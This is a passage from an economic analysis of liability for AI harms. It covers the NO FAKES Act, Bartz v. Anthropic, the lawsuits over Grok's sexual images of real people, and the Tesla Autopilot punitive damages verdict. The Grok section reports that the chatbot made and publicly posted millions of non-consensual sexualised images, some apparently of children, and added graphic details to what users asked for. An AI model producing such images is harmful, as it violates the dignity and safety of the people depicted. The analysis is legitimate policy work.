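The Senate's text offers video sites a safe harbour, which protects them from liability if they take certain steps. A site must remove a replica as soon as is feasible after receiving a valid complaint, remove exact copies that users upload later, and take reasonable steps to notify both the person who complained and the user who posted the replica. A site that does all this owes nothing, even if people watched the replica for weeks before anyone complained.

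This works much like a negligence standard, except that the legislature specifies the required care in advance. Suppose a video site hosts 1,000 unauthorised replicas a year, each causing $4,000 of harm. A system for handling complaints costs $500,000 and halves the harm. For another $600,000, the site could look for replicas before anyone complains, which would reduce the remaining harm to $800,000. If it ignores complaints, 20 victims will sue and win $750,000 each. The figures below are in millions of dollars a year.

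| What the site does | Cost of precaution | Remaining harm | Total social cost | Site's own cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores complaints | 0 | 4 | 4 | 15 |
| Removes replicas after complaints | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Also looks for replicas itself | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 1.1 |

The site will set up the complaints system but won't look for replicas. Looking for them would cost $600,000 and save society $1.2 million, but the site already owes nothing, so it wouldn't gain from the extra spending. Under the bill, services also have no duty to monitor what users post, apart from the required removals.

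The example also shows one reason to set the top tier high. If careless sites paid $25,000 per work, 20 lawsuits would cost $500,000, the same as the complaints system, so the site would have no financial reason to choose the system. When taking the listed steps greatly reduces liability, they are clearly worthwhile even if few victims sue.

Companies can see what they must do from a written list more easily than from a general duty of reasonable care. But the list's quality depends on what the legislature put in it. The rule on later copies relies on a "digital fingerprint", which can be a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file. Identical files have the same hash, but cropping a video or changing a single pixel produces a different one. Software that recognises altered copies exists but costs more. The bill lets each service choose its method, so a company that wants only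 to meet the requirement can use the cheaper hash.

#### When knowledge creates liability

User-upload sites become liable after a complaint or a court order. Companies that are not online services become liable only if they actually know that a replica is unauthorised, or wilfully avoid knowing. This knowledge requirement protects deceived businesses, but it can also make it profitable for a company not to know whether a replica is authorised.

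Suppose a company sells 10,000 synthetic voices for advertisements and suspects that some imitate real actors. An audit would cost $100,000 and identify 50 such voices, each earning $20,000 a year. The company would have to withdraw all 50, so the audit would cost it $1.1 million in the first year. Without the audit, perhaps five actors would recognise themselves and complain, and withdrawing those voices would cost $100,000.

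The ban on wilful avoidance may not change this result. In a 2011 patent case, the Supreme Court held that wilful blindness requires believing that a fact is probably true and taking deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. If courts read the bill the same way, a company that simply never commissions an audit could escape the ban.

Two provisions make searching for replicas less risky. A company that is not an online service owes nothing if it removes a replica as soon as is feasible after learning of it, so an audit costs it income but does not lead to damages. Using a tool to remove content also does not by itself prove knowledge of a particular violation. These provisions reduce the penalty for searching but do not reward it. A rule that made the company liable for replicas it should have found would give it a reason to audit, but courts would have to decide how much searching was reasonable.

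### Dividing liability between developer, service and user

Suppose someone uses an image model to make a fake advertisement featuring a well-known doctor and posts it on a video site. The user is most to blame, and the bill would let the doctor obtain a subpoena for the user's identity. But the user may be abroad or have no money. The site can take the advertisement down, but usually only after people have seen it. The model's developer could have refused to generate the doctor's face, which would have protected the doctor on every site.

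Under the bill, the user would owe $5,000 and the site between nothing and $750,000. The developer would owe nothing for the user's advertisement if it offered the model as a general-purpose tool. Music Business Worldwide reports that Google and OpenAI support the bill, and this exemption may help explain why. Developers sometimes add safeguards without the threat of damages. In October 2025, OpenAI tightened the controls on its video generator, Sora 2, after the actor Bryan Cranston complained that it had reproduced his voice and likeness. A famous actor with a union's support can apply such pressure more easily than a local doctor can.

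Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, analyzes mathematically how responsibility further down the supply chain affects a developer. In this analysis, one provider supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it for customer service. The provider first decides how much to spend on making the model safer. It then bargains with each business over a fee, and each business decides how much more to spend on safety before competing for customers. When accidents happen, only the businesses face fines or damage to their reputations.

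Each business's accident cost is proportional to b/N^β, where b is the penalty for unsafe behaviour, N is the amount of safety training data, and β measures how quickly more data reduces accidents. If the businesses pay for the last units of safety data themselves, the amount they choose is proportional to b^(1/(1+β)). If β is 1, doubling the penalty raises the amount of safety data by 41%, cuts the accident rate by 29%, and raises the business's combined cost of safety and accidents by 41%. Higher penalties therefore increase safety spending and reduce profits, which Tsoy notes might slow the adoption of AI. In the same model, strict minimum safety requirements could drive the provider out of the market.

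The provider has a reason to invest even though it pays no damages, because businesses will pay more for a safer model. But it may invest too little, because it gets only part of the benefit when it bargains over fees. Suppose a safeguard would cost the provider $3 million and save ten businesses $500,000 each. The safeguard is worth building, since it would save $5 million in total. But if the provider can capture only half of that saving in higher fees, it will not build the safeguard, because the $2.5 million in extra fees would not cover the cost.

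Making the provider liable may not solve this problem. Tsoy finds that an extension of the model in which the provider is liable behaves similarly, and a simple version of the bargaining suggests why. A liable provider would ask for higher fees to cover the damages it expected to pay. If building the safeguard then cut those expected damages by $5 million, its customers would bargain for lower fees, and it would again keep only half the saving.

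The result should be different when the provider sells at a fixed published price. A liable provider would then keep the whole $5 million and build the safeguard. If only its customers were liable, the provider would gain only to the extent that safety attracted more business. Many developers sell access to thousands of small customers at published prices, so in those markets it probably matters which party the law makes liable.

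If the developer bore all the liability and raised everyone's fees by the same amount to cover expected damages, a careless site would pay no more than a careful one and would lose its reason to remove replicas. It makes more sense for each party to pay when it omits a precaution that it could have taken more cheaply than the others. In the case of the fake advertisement, the parties who should pay are a developer that ignored a cheap way to block such requests, a site that ignored a complaint, and a user who set out to deceive. The bill covers the site and the user. Adding the developer would have a drawback, because a model that refuses every request for a real face also refuses lawful satire.

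Tsoy covers frequent, modest errors, such as bad advice and toxic language, and excludes catastrophic risks. Tsoy also assumes that more training data steadily reduces accidents and that the businesses suffer when an accident happens. When the victim is a stranger, like the doctor in the advertisement, that last assumption holds only if the law makes the businesses pay.

### The dispute over $750,000

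Supporters present the bill as protection for everyone against exploitation and fraud. An open letter from members of the actors' union drew 16,000 signatures (Fuster, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA's Anti-Deepfake Bill Endorsement Draws 16,000 Signatures*). Senator Marsha Blackburn argues that AI should not give "scammers and online predators a free pass" (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2026, *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes*). Separate laws deal with sexual deepfakes, such as those made with the chatbot Grok.

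The link to fraud is a good reason for high damages. If the fake doctor sells a worthless cure to thousands of viewers, they may lose far more than the real doctor does, but only the real doctor can sue under the bill. An award that looks excessive compared with the doctor's loss may still be smaller than the total harm.

*The Real Costs of the NO FAKES Act* (2025), from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, makes the opposing case. The group calls the sums in the 2025 version, which had the same top tier, "far in excess of plausible actual harms". For a replica that causes $10,000 of harm, $750,000 is the right amount only if services pay for one violation in 75. That amount may be about right for obscure victims, who rarely find the replica, but it is far too much for celebrities whose lawyers look for replicas every day.

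CCIA calculates that 1,334 uploads could produce more than $1 billion in damages. The arithmetic is correct, but it applies to a service that received complaints and made no good-faith effort to deal with them. A service that made a good-faith effort but failed to remove any of the 1,334 uploads in time would owe about $33 million, and one that removed them all in time would owe nothing. CCIA also cites a $1 billion copyright award against the internet provider Cox, but an appeals court threw out that award in 2024.

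The group's estimate of compliance costs is more relevant to a small company acting in good faith. The group assumes a start-up with 10 million stored files, one million new uploads a month and $8.7 million in capital. At five cents a file, fingerprinting the existing files costs $500,000 and fingerprinting new ones costs $600,000 a year. Handling 5,000 complaints a month at $9 each adds $540,000 a year, so the first year costs $1.64 million, or 19% of the start-up's capital. The cost per file and the number of complaints are both probably too high. Computing a simple hash costs far less than five cents, and 5,000 complaints a month means one upload in 200 draws a complaint about a replica. At one in 2,000, the complaints would cost $54,000 a year.

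#### Why services may remove too much

The more serious objection is that services will remove lawful material. Suppose a site would earn $5 from a satirical video, someone complains, and the site thinks there is a 1% chance that a court would find the video unlawful. Even at the lower rate of $25,000, the expected liability for leaving it up is $250, so the site will remove it. The site would remove 99 lawful videos to avoid liability for a single unlawful one, because it pays the damages if it leaves an unlawful video up but bears almost none of the public's loss when it removes a lawful one.

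The bill exempts news, commentary, satire and parody, but a site must judge whether an exemption applies. A registered service that reasonably believed a video was not a digital replica owes only actual damages. On a literal reading, this limit does not cover a service that recognised a replica but reasonably believed it was parody, which is the harder case and the one that worried Cruz.

The 2025 version had no ordinary way to get a video restored, which CCIA objected to. *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, lists a counter-notice procedure among the changes made in 2026. But the user must sign the counter-notice before a notary, and the site may choose not to restore the video and must wait at least 14 days if it does. Few people will visit a notary to get a joke restored, and a joke about an election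 may have lost its value after two weeks.

Few users will probably object, judging by copyright law, which has used complaints and counter-notices since 1998. CCIA reports that users disputed fewer than 1% of automated copyright claims, but up to 60% of those disputes ended in the user's favour. The share of all removals that were wrong is probably lower, because users with stronger cases are more likely to dispute claims. The bill would discourage false complaints with a penalty of $25,000 for each knowing misrepresentation, including a failure to consider in good faith whether an exemption applied. The user would need to sue to collect it.

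### Copyright damages in *Bartz v. Anthropic*

Copyright law has already exposed a frontier developer to fixed damages. American courts can award between $750 and $30,000 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. These damages are generally available only for works registered with the Copyright Office in time. In August 2024 the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic, which had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books.

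Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training models on the books was lawful, as was scanning books the company had bought, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. The following month he allowed a class action over the pirated library. Removing duplicates and works without a timely registration left 482,460 works.

The minimum award for that many works was about $362 million, and the maximum for wilful infringement was about $72 billion. Anthropic told an appeals court that damages on this scale would pressure it to settle regardless of the merits. In September 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,100 per work before legal fees. This was four times the minimum and about 2% of the maximum, so the maximum again mattered mainly as a threat in negotiation.

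Whether $3,100 was too much depends on what the authors lost. If they lost one sale of a $20 book, the settlement was right only if a company like Anthropic could expect to pay for about one in 155 of the books it pirated. The price of a copy is the best measure of the loss, even though authors could point out that publishers were already selling AI companies the right to train on books, and that HarperCollins had offered its authors $2,500 a title for a three-year licence. Under Alsup's ruling, Anthropic needed no such licence for books it had bought.

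Anthropic had begun to change its behaviour before anyone sued. Early in 2024 it hired a former head of Google's book-scanning partnerships and started buying printed books in bulk, cutting off their bindings and scanning the pages, at a cost of many millions of dollars. Internal records quoted in Alsup's ruling show that the company had become less keen on pirated books "for legal reasons". This is fairly direct evidence that expected liability changed what a frontier developer spent, although the company kept the pirated files. Any share of the settlement that insurers paid would weaken the future incentive, and Anthropic's prospectus is relevant to whether they paid any.

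The settlement required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files but not to retrain or withdraw any model, and it left authors free to sue over what the models produce. For other developers, pirating a registered book might cost about $3,100, while buying and scanning one would cost perhaps $20 or $30. That difference gives them a strong reason to buy their books but no additional reason to make the resulting models safer.

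## Grok's sexual images of real people

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking the chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results in public. Elon Musk's company xAI had built Grok and also owned X, so one business was both the developer and the online service, which the NO FAKES Act treats separately. (xAI has since joined SpaceX and now calls itself SpaceX Super Intelligence.)

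According to the *Class Action Complaint* (2026) that Jane Doe, a South Carolina woman, filed in January, users only had to reply to someone else's photograph, tag Grok's account and describe the change they wanted. Grok then altered the photograph and posted it from its own account. OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026) describes a later suit by Virginia, which alleges that most major developers had designed their products to refuse such requests. In its published instructions, xAI told Grok to "assume good intent", and it advertised a "spicy mode".

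### How many images, and of whom

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) estimated in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok had posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, estimated that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images, including images of men and children. It used AI to help classify a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok made between December 29 and January 9. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, 12,995 of the sample were sexualised. Roughly 100 appeared to show children, which implies about 23,000 among all 4.6 million images.

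With a sample that large, sampling error could change the total by only about 30,000 images either way, but the figure for children by about a fifth. The number of people the images harmed is more uncertain. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes that the Center did not assess whether the people shown had consented, and one woman could appear in hundreds of images. Nobody has published an estimate of the number of victims, which a court would need to award damages per person.

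Doe posted a fully clothed photograph of herself and found the next day that Grok had edited it to show her in a bikini, according to Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok Undressing Controversy*. Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of MuslimGirl.com, alleges that Grok removed her hijab and wrote a racial slur on her forehead. She says that when she reported the images, X hid them from her but left them visible to everyone else (complaint summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images*, 2026). Jess Asato, a British MP who had criticised Grok, is suing in London over images that include a video depicting her being chloroformed.

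### What made xAI restrict Grok

Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* gives the dates of the company's first two restrictions, and the table lists them alongside the pressures on the company.

| Date | Pressure on xAI | What xAI did |
|---|---|---|
| December 29, 2025 | | Let X users alter real photographs |
| January 8–9, 2026 | Public outcry; regulators ask questions | Limited image tools on X to paying subscribers |
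| January 9–12 | US senators ask Apple and Google to remove the apps; Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok; Britain's regulator opens an investigation | |
| January 13–14 | The Senate passes the DEFIANCE Act; California's attorney general opens an investigation | Restricted edits that undress real people on X |
| January 15–27 | First private suits; 35 attorneys general send a letter | |
| March | Tennessee teenagers file a class action | |
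| July | The teenagers' suit gains two plaintiffs | Sued a user |
| November | Al-Khatahtbeh, Virginia and Oregon sue | |

Both restrictions came before the first private suit, so no filed claim for damages can explain them. Indonesia's ban came a day or two after the subscription requirement, although OPB presents the requirement as a response to the foreign bans. The January 14 restrictions are more plausibly a response to the bans. Indonesia and Malaysia had just shown that a government could cut the company off from a whole country over a weekend, and both restored access within weeks, after the company described new safeguards. SpaceX later warned investors about "loss of access to certain markets, which has occurred in the past", as Satter, Wang and Dastin reported.

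The restrictions' scope also suggests that xAI was responding to regulators. Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026) reports that xAI blocked users from generating people in revealing clothes "where it's illegal". A company mainly trying to avoid harm, or lawsuits from victims anywhere, would have had little reason to limit the block to those places.

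The restrictions also left gaps. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* says the separate Grok app reportedly still undressed real people after January 14. When Reuters reporters tested Grok in early February, it produced sexualised images even when they said the person had not consented. By then the company faced private suits and knew that a jury would probably punish it more severely for harm it had allowed to continue. If the threat of damages had been strong, the company should have closed the gaps quickly, unless doing so was technically harder than it looks.

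Other pressures are harder to assess. Apple and Google could have hurt xAI immediately by removing the apps, but they left them available. PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's spicy mode as a risk* quotes SpaceX's prospectus on possible "user or advertiser backlash", but this is a standard warning and does not show whether any advertiser left.

The order of events doesn't rule out that damages influenced the company, because a company can act on a lawsuit it expects. The company's lawyers must have foreseen claims by the first week of January, and the day before the second restriction, the Senate voted for a new right to sue. Several pressures also came within the same few days. Internal messages could show which of them executives discussed, and the lawsuits may eventually make those messages public.

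The evidence about the original launch is clearer. In December 2025, American law already allowed several kinds of claims over sexual images, but the prospect of paying such claims did not lead xAI to add the safeguard its rivals had.

### What the plaintiffs claim

Doe wants to represent everyone in the United States whom Grok depicted in a sexualised image without consent. She asks for compensatory, statutory and punitive damages, and presumed damages, which a court can award without proof of loss (Top Class Actions (2026)). Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* lists design defect, public nuisance and misuse of her likeness among her legal theories.

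The design-defect claim bears most directly on precaution, because it depends on whether xAI could reasonably have built a safer product. The refusals built into rival systems are good evidence that it could. But courts seldom allow this kind of claim for injuries to feelings and reputation like Doe's, and she must also persuade the court that Grok is a product.

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the whole community, such as clean water or safe streets. American states and cities have used the theory against opioid companies. It suits a large number of images better than a single one, and it allows a court to order the company to stop. A private plaintiff normally has to show that she suffered a different kind of harm from that suffered by the general public. Someone shown in the images could probably do so.

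Under California's publicity statute, a company that knowingly uses someone's likeness without consent, in a product or to sell one, owes $750 or the actual loss, whichever is greater, plus its profits from the use. If each of the 1.8 million images showed a different woman who could collect $750, xAI would owe $1.35 billion. The real figure would be much lower, since many of the women appeared more than once or live outside the United States, and some may have requested the images themselves.

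Claims by children could produce larger awards. Three Tennessee teenagers sued the company in March on behalf of potentially thousands of children, according to Law360's *Grok Makes Child Abuse Images For XAI's Profit, Victims Say*. They accuse it of, among other things, producing and distributing child sexual abuse material. Federal law lets victims of those offences recover $150,000 each without proving the amount of their loss. If 1,000 children won that sum, the company would owe $150 million.

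*Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (Huo, 2026) reported that in July the teenagers also added Stability AI, whose image models anyone can download, to their suit. The plaintiffs' law firm, Lieff Cabraser, alleges that third parties built "nudify" apps on those models. Stability AI cannot add a safeguard to copies people already have, so damages could only have influenced what it did before release.

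Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation of its consumer protection law, plus the company's gains from breaking it. At that rate, 141,600 violations, or about one for every 62 Virginians, would bring penalties of $354 million, the total SpaceX had set aside for all its lawsuits by the summer. As in New Mexico's case against Meta, the size of the penalty depends heavily on what the court counts as a violation, and part of the claim concerns misleading statements rather than the images themselves.

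#### The company's defence

xAI places responsibility on the people who typed the requests. In July it sued a South Carolina man whom it accuses of using Grok to make child abuse images, in what Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, describes as the first such case. After Virginia and Oregon sued, the company called such images abhorrent and said that the individuals who try to create them should face prosecution (Barmann (2026), in *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*).

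In American courts, this argument leads to Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that protects websites from liability for information that others provide. If a user uploads a fake nude to an ordinary website, Section 230 generally prevents the victim from suing the site over it. The law does not protect a company from liability for material it helped create.

The user gave Grok the photograph and the instruction, and the model made the new image. xAI can argue that the user decided what the image would show. The plaintiffs can answer that no sexual image existed until xAI's system generated it, and that an account xAI controls then published it. Claims Journal quotes Asato's statement that the company has admitted its system "rewrote user requests to add its own graphic details". This could matter a good deal in an American court, because a company that adds sexual content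 to a request has helped create the result.

The design-defect claim could avoid Section 230. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed parents to sue Snap over a filter that displayed a user's speed, which they said had encouraged their sons to drive at more than 100 miles an hour. The court held that the claim concerned the design of Snap's product rather than anything a user had published. But federal courts in California apply Section 230 to state publicity claims, so Doe's claim for misuse of her likeness probably depends on showing that xAI helped create the images.

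Two early rulings in the women's case went against xAI without deciding whether it is liable. A judge let the plaintiffs stay anonymous because their fear of retaliation was reasonable (Law360, *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*). The court also refused to pause the case or move it to Texas (Law360, *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*). The first ruling probably matters more for deterrence, because victims who have to attach their names to sexual images of themselves will often choose not to sue, which reduces expected liability.

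### Two federal measures aimed mainly at users and hosts

The DEFIANCE Act would let people sue over sexually explicit fakes of themselves. A victim could claim $150,000, or $250,000 if the fake was connected to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. Alternatively, the victim could claim actual losses and the defendant's profits. The bill covers anyone who knowingly solicits or shares such a fake, or makes one in order to share it, if they know that the person depicted did not consent or recklessly disregard whether that person did. The Senate passed the bill without objection in January 2026 and sent it to the House, which never voted on the version the Senate passed in 2024.

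The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images, including AI fakes, without consent. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child. Since May 19, 2026, sites that host users' posts have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission can seek penalties of more than $50,000 for each violation, but victims cannot sue for damages under the Act.

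| Measure | User who requests and shares the image | Site that hosts it | Developer of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEFIANCE Act (bill): $150,000 or $250,000 | Liable | Only if it acts knowingly | Only if it acts knowingly |
| Take It Down Act: prison | Liable | Only if it acts knowingly | Only if it acts knowingly |
| Take It Down Act: removal in 48 hours | No duty | Must remove | No duty |
| Design-defect claim: actual loss, possibly punitive damages | Not liable | Not liable for hosting alone | Liable if a safer design was reasonable |

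A developer that only supplies a general-purpose model will rarely know about a particular image, so neither measure gives it much reason to add safeguards. xAI is less typical because Grok posted the images itself, and plaintiffs could argue that after the first few days the company knew what was happening. Both measures also cover only nudity and sexual acts, so they generally would not apply to a picture of someone in a bikini, which is what Doe found.

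Large damages against users may deter less than they appear to. If a user has $10,000 and a one in 100 chance of being caught and sued, the expected payment is $100, whether the law sets damages at $150,000 or $250,000. Many users are anonymous or abroad, which makes them even less likely to be caught.

The removal duty helps victims, and might have helped Al-Khatahtbeh if it had applied in January and her images had been explicit enough. But it starts only when someone complains. Engadget reports that Grok produced an estimated 190 sexualised images a minute. At that rate, it could have produced about 550,000 more in the 48 hours allowed for removing one, all of which a safeguard in the model would have prevented.

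### The cost of the missing safeguard

xAI has not published what it would have cost to block the images. Amazon's list price for software that detects nudity and swimwear in pictures is about $1 per 1,000 images. At that price, checking all 4.6 million images would have cost $4,600. Staff would also have had to set up the filter and correct its mistakes, but even at 1,000 times the price the bill would have been $4.6 million.

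Seven women who each won $750 under California's publicity statute would together receive more than $4,600. If computing were the only cost, even a small chance of liability should therefore have made the safeguard worthwhile.

The larger cost of precaution was probably lost business, since forgone income counts as a cost too. Virginia alleges that xAI removed standard safeguards to bring tens of millions of new users to a product that was falling behind. No published figure shows how much the sexual images earned, but SpaceX's accounts allow a rough comparison. By August 2026 the company had set aside $354 million for lawsuits it would probably lose or settle (MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026)). To bring in that much from X Premium subscriptions at $8 a month, it would need 3.7 million extra subscribers for a year.

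That comparison overstates the liability for Grok's images, because the litigation SpaceX disclosed also includes privacy and patent disputes (Swift, 2026, *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP*). *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* reports that the reserve stood at $530 million in December 2025, when the images had only just begun to appear. It then fell by a third, to $350 million, while the suits over Grok were accumulating. A reserve also leaves out losses that accountants cannot yet estimate, which may include most of the Grok claims.

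The company could certainly pay damages. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) shows $51.3 billion in cash at the end of September, enough for about 342,000 awards of $150,000. Even so, xAI's expected liability in December 2025 was probably low, because no American court had made a developer pay for a sexual image that a user requested, many victims would never sue, and Section 230 gave the company a plausible defence against those who did.

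## The Tesla Autopilot verdict and the theory of punitive damages

A company that expects to pay for only some of the harm it causes, as xAI probably did, will spend too little on precaution. Economists' usual answer is to raise the damages in the cases where the company does pay. American courts can do this through punitive damages. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami imposed $200 million in punitive damages on Tesla over a fatal crash involving Autopilot, which steers a car and controls its speed using software trained to recognise roads and obstacles. The driver is supposed to keep watching the road while Autopilot is on.

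### The crash and the verdict

On the evening of April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla home to Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. In its *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida lists the undisputed facts. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles an hour on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62. Then he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet, but it did not warn him about them or make an emergency stop. It hit the Chevrolet, which struck two people standing nearby, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

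The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had left out three precautions: blocking Autopilot on unsuitable roads (geofencing), using a camera to check that drivers were watching, and making the car brake for obstacles outside its lane. Tesla's own manual said that the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet the software let McGee use it on a two-lane county road. Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* (2025) reports that an engineer who testified for the plaintiffs found that the car's map had marked the area as a "restricted Autosteer zone". Autopilot had also shut McGee out 23 times in three months for not paying attention, but he often parked briefly and switched it back on.

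Tesla (2025) blamed the driver alone and argued that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash. McGee accepted that he was responsible for driving safely, and the plaintiffs' experts conceded that he might have been just as distracted without Autopilot.

Jurors valued the harm at $129 million and assigned 67% of the fault to McGee, who had already settled, and 33% to Tesla. Tesla's share was $42.6 million. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that $19.5 million of this was for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million was for Angulo. Punitive damages brought the total Tesla owed to $243 million. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million.

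Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August.

### The damages multiplier

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that fines should rise as the chance of catching an offender falls. Robert Cooter applied the idea to punitive damages in the 1980s, and Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell worked it out in detail in *Punitive Damages: An Economic Analysis* (1998). Suppose a developer causes harm h and has to pay damages D with probability q. Its expected payment is q × D. Its incentive is right when this equals h, so D should be h/q, which makes the damages multiplier 1/q.

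The developer from the earlier example could cause $100 million of harm and should spend $4 million a year on precaution. The table shows, in millions of dollars a year, what happens under strict liability if the developer has only a one-in-four chance of paying.

| Precaution | Total social cost | Developer's cost if damages are $100 million | Developer's cost if damages are $400 million |
|---|---|---|---|
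| 0 | 10 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 2 | 7 | 3.25 | 7 |
| 4 | 6 | 4.5 | 6 |
| 6 | 7 | 6.25 | 7 |

With ordinary compensation, the developer spends nothing on precaution because its expected liability is $2.5 million. A multiplier of four makes its costs equal to society's again, so it spends $4 million. Of the $400 million award, $100 million is compensation and $300 million is punitive. Courts usually quote the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages, which is one less than the multiplier.

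Under the formula, a company that is certain to pay should owe no punitive damages, however badly it behaved. Polinsky and Shavell applied this to the *Exxon Valdez*, the tanker that spilled 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989. The spill was impossible to miss, and there was no doubt whose ship had caused it.

The formula also assumes that the developer can pay $400 million and that the harm has already happened. Weil's proposal to use punitive damages for near misses drops the second assumption.

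### How likely Tesla was to pay

A fatal crash is hard to hide, so any doubt about whether Tesla would pay damages came mostly from the difficulty of proving that Autopilot was at fault. Before the Miami trial, Autopilot was a suspected factor in more than a dozen American deaths, but no court had made a significant finding of liability, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Thadani and Siddiqui's *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* reports that Tesla had won two trials over alleged design flaws and settled at least four other cases.

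The victims in this case were also unusual. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* points out that most fatal Autopilot crashes kill the driver. In most states, a driver who was 67% at fault would recover nothing.

The other obstacle was getting evidence. Within minutes of the crash, the car sent Tesla a file showing what its cameras had detected, but for years Tesla told the plaintiffs that it did not have the file. In October 2024, a hacker helping the plaintiffs found traces of it in a copy of the data on the car's computer. Tesla found the file on its own servers only after that. Its lawyer called the company's handling of the data "clumsy". Judge Bloom did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the file on purpose, but she ordered the company to pay what the plaintiffs had spent on recovering it.

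These facts allow only a rough estimate of q. If there were 12 deaths and Tesla paid in full for five of them, q was about 40%. Companies usually settle for less than the full harm, which would lower q. But some of the crashes would have happened even with a better-designed Autopilot, and excluding those would raise q.

The right award also depends on how much of the harm it is based on. The jury held Tesla responsible for a third of the harm, but a company that always pays a third of the harm has too little reason to prevent it. In the $100 million example, such a developer would expect to pay $3.3 million if it spent nothing on precaution, so it would not spend $4 million. If a precaution by Tesla could have prevented the whole loss, the multiplier should apply to all $129 million, and a q of 40% would justify a total payment of about $320 million. Tesla argues that the jury's valuation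 of the harm, which exceeded the $109 million the plaintiffs asked for, was too high. If the harm were valued at the $69 million Tesla proposed, the same q would justify a total payment of about $170 million.

The actual award of $243 million falls between the two, so it is at least the right order of magnitude. A different guess about q would change this conclusion. The verdict came more than six years after the crash, and at a 10% discount rate, $243 million in August 2025 was worth only about $133 million on the day of the crash.

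Courts and legislatures can also raise q by making companies keep crash data and hand it over promptly, which allows a smaller multiplier. The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla had since tightened its controls and that he could not recover the same data today. That would lower q. AI developers are in a similar position, because they hold most of the logs and test results that a victim would need.

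### What juries consider

According to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla’s “Nuclear” Verdict*, the judge told jurors to consider how much Tesla knew about the danger, how serious its misconduct was, and its financial resources. The judge did not ask them to estimate q. The award had to be large enough to punish Tesla without destroying it. Jurors could award punitive damages only if they found clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence.

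The law firm Hanson Bridgett thinks it is hard to call the award unreasonable for a company worth about $1 trillion. The award was about 0.02% of that value. Polinsky and Shavell argue that a company's wealth should not matter as long as it can pay the damages, because the same precautions are worth taking at a large company and a small one.

How badly the company behaved matters more if the purpose is to punish, but it can also matter for deterrence, because concealing evidence lowers q. Missy Cummings, who testified for the plaintiffs, said on a podcast that she thought the jurors awarded punitive damages because of the missing data. If so, their reasoning was closer to the economists' than to their instructions, though they may have punished Tesla for a concealment that the judge did not find to be deliberate.

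*Do People Want Optimal Deterrence?* (2000), by Cass Sunstein, David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman, reports experiments in which participants chose punitive damages for cases that differed in how likely the wrongdoer was to be caught. That likelihood had no significant effect on the damages they chose, whereas Becker's theory calls for higher damages when the wrongdoer is less likely to be caught.

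In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), W. Kip Viscusi, an economist who has long criticised punitive damages, asked mock jurors to consider a carmaker that had decided against a safety improvement. They tended to punish the company more if it had first compared the cost of the improvement with the lives it would save. The economic model expects a careful company to make that comparison. An AI developer that foresaw this reaction might avoid writing down estimates of the harm its model could do, and would then choose its precautions with less information.

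### Limits on punitive damages

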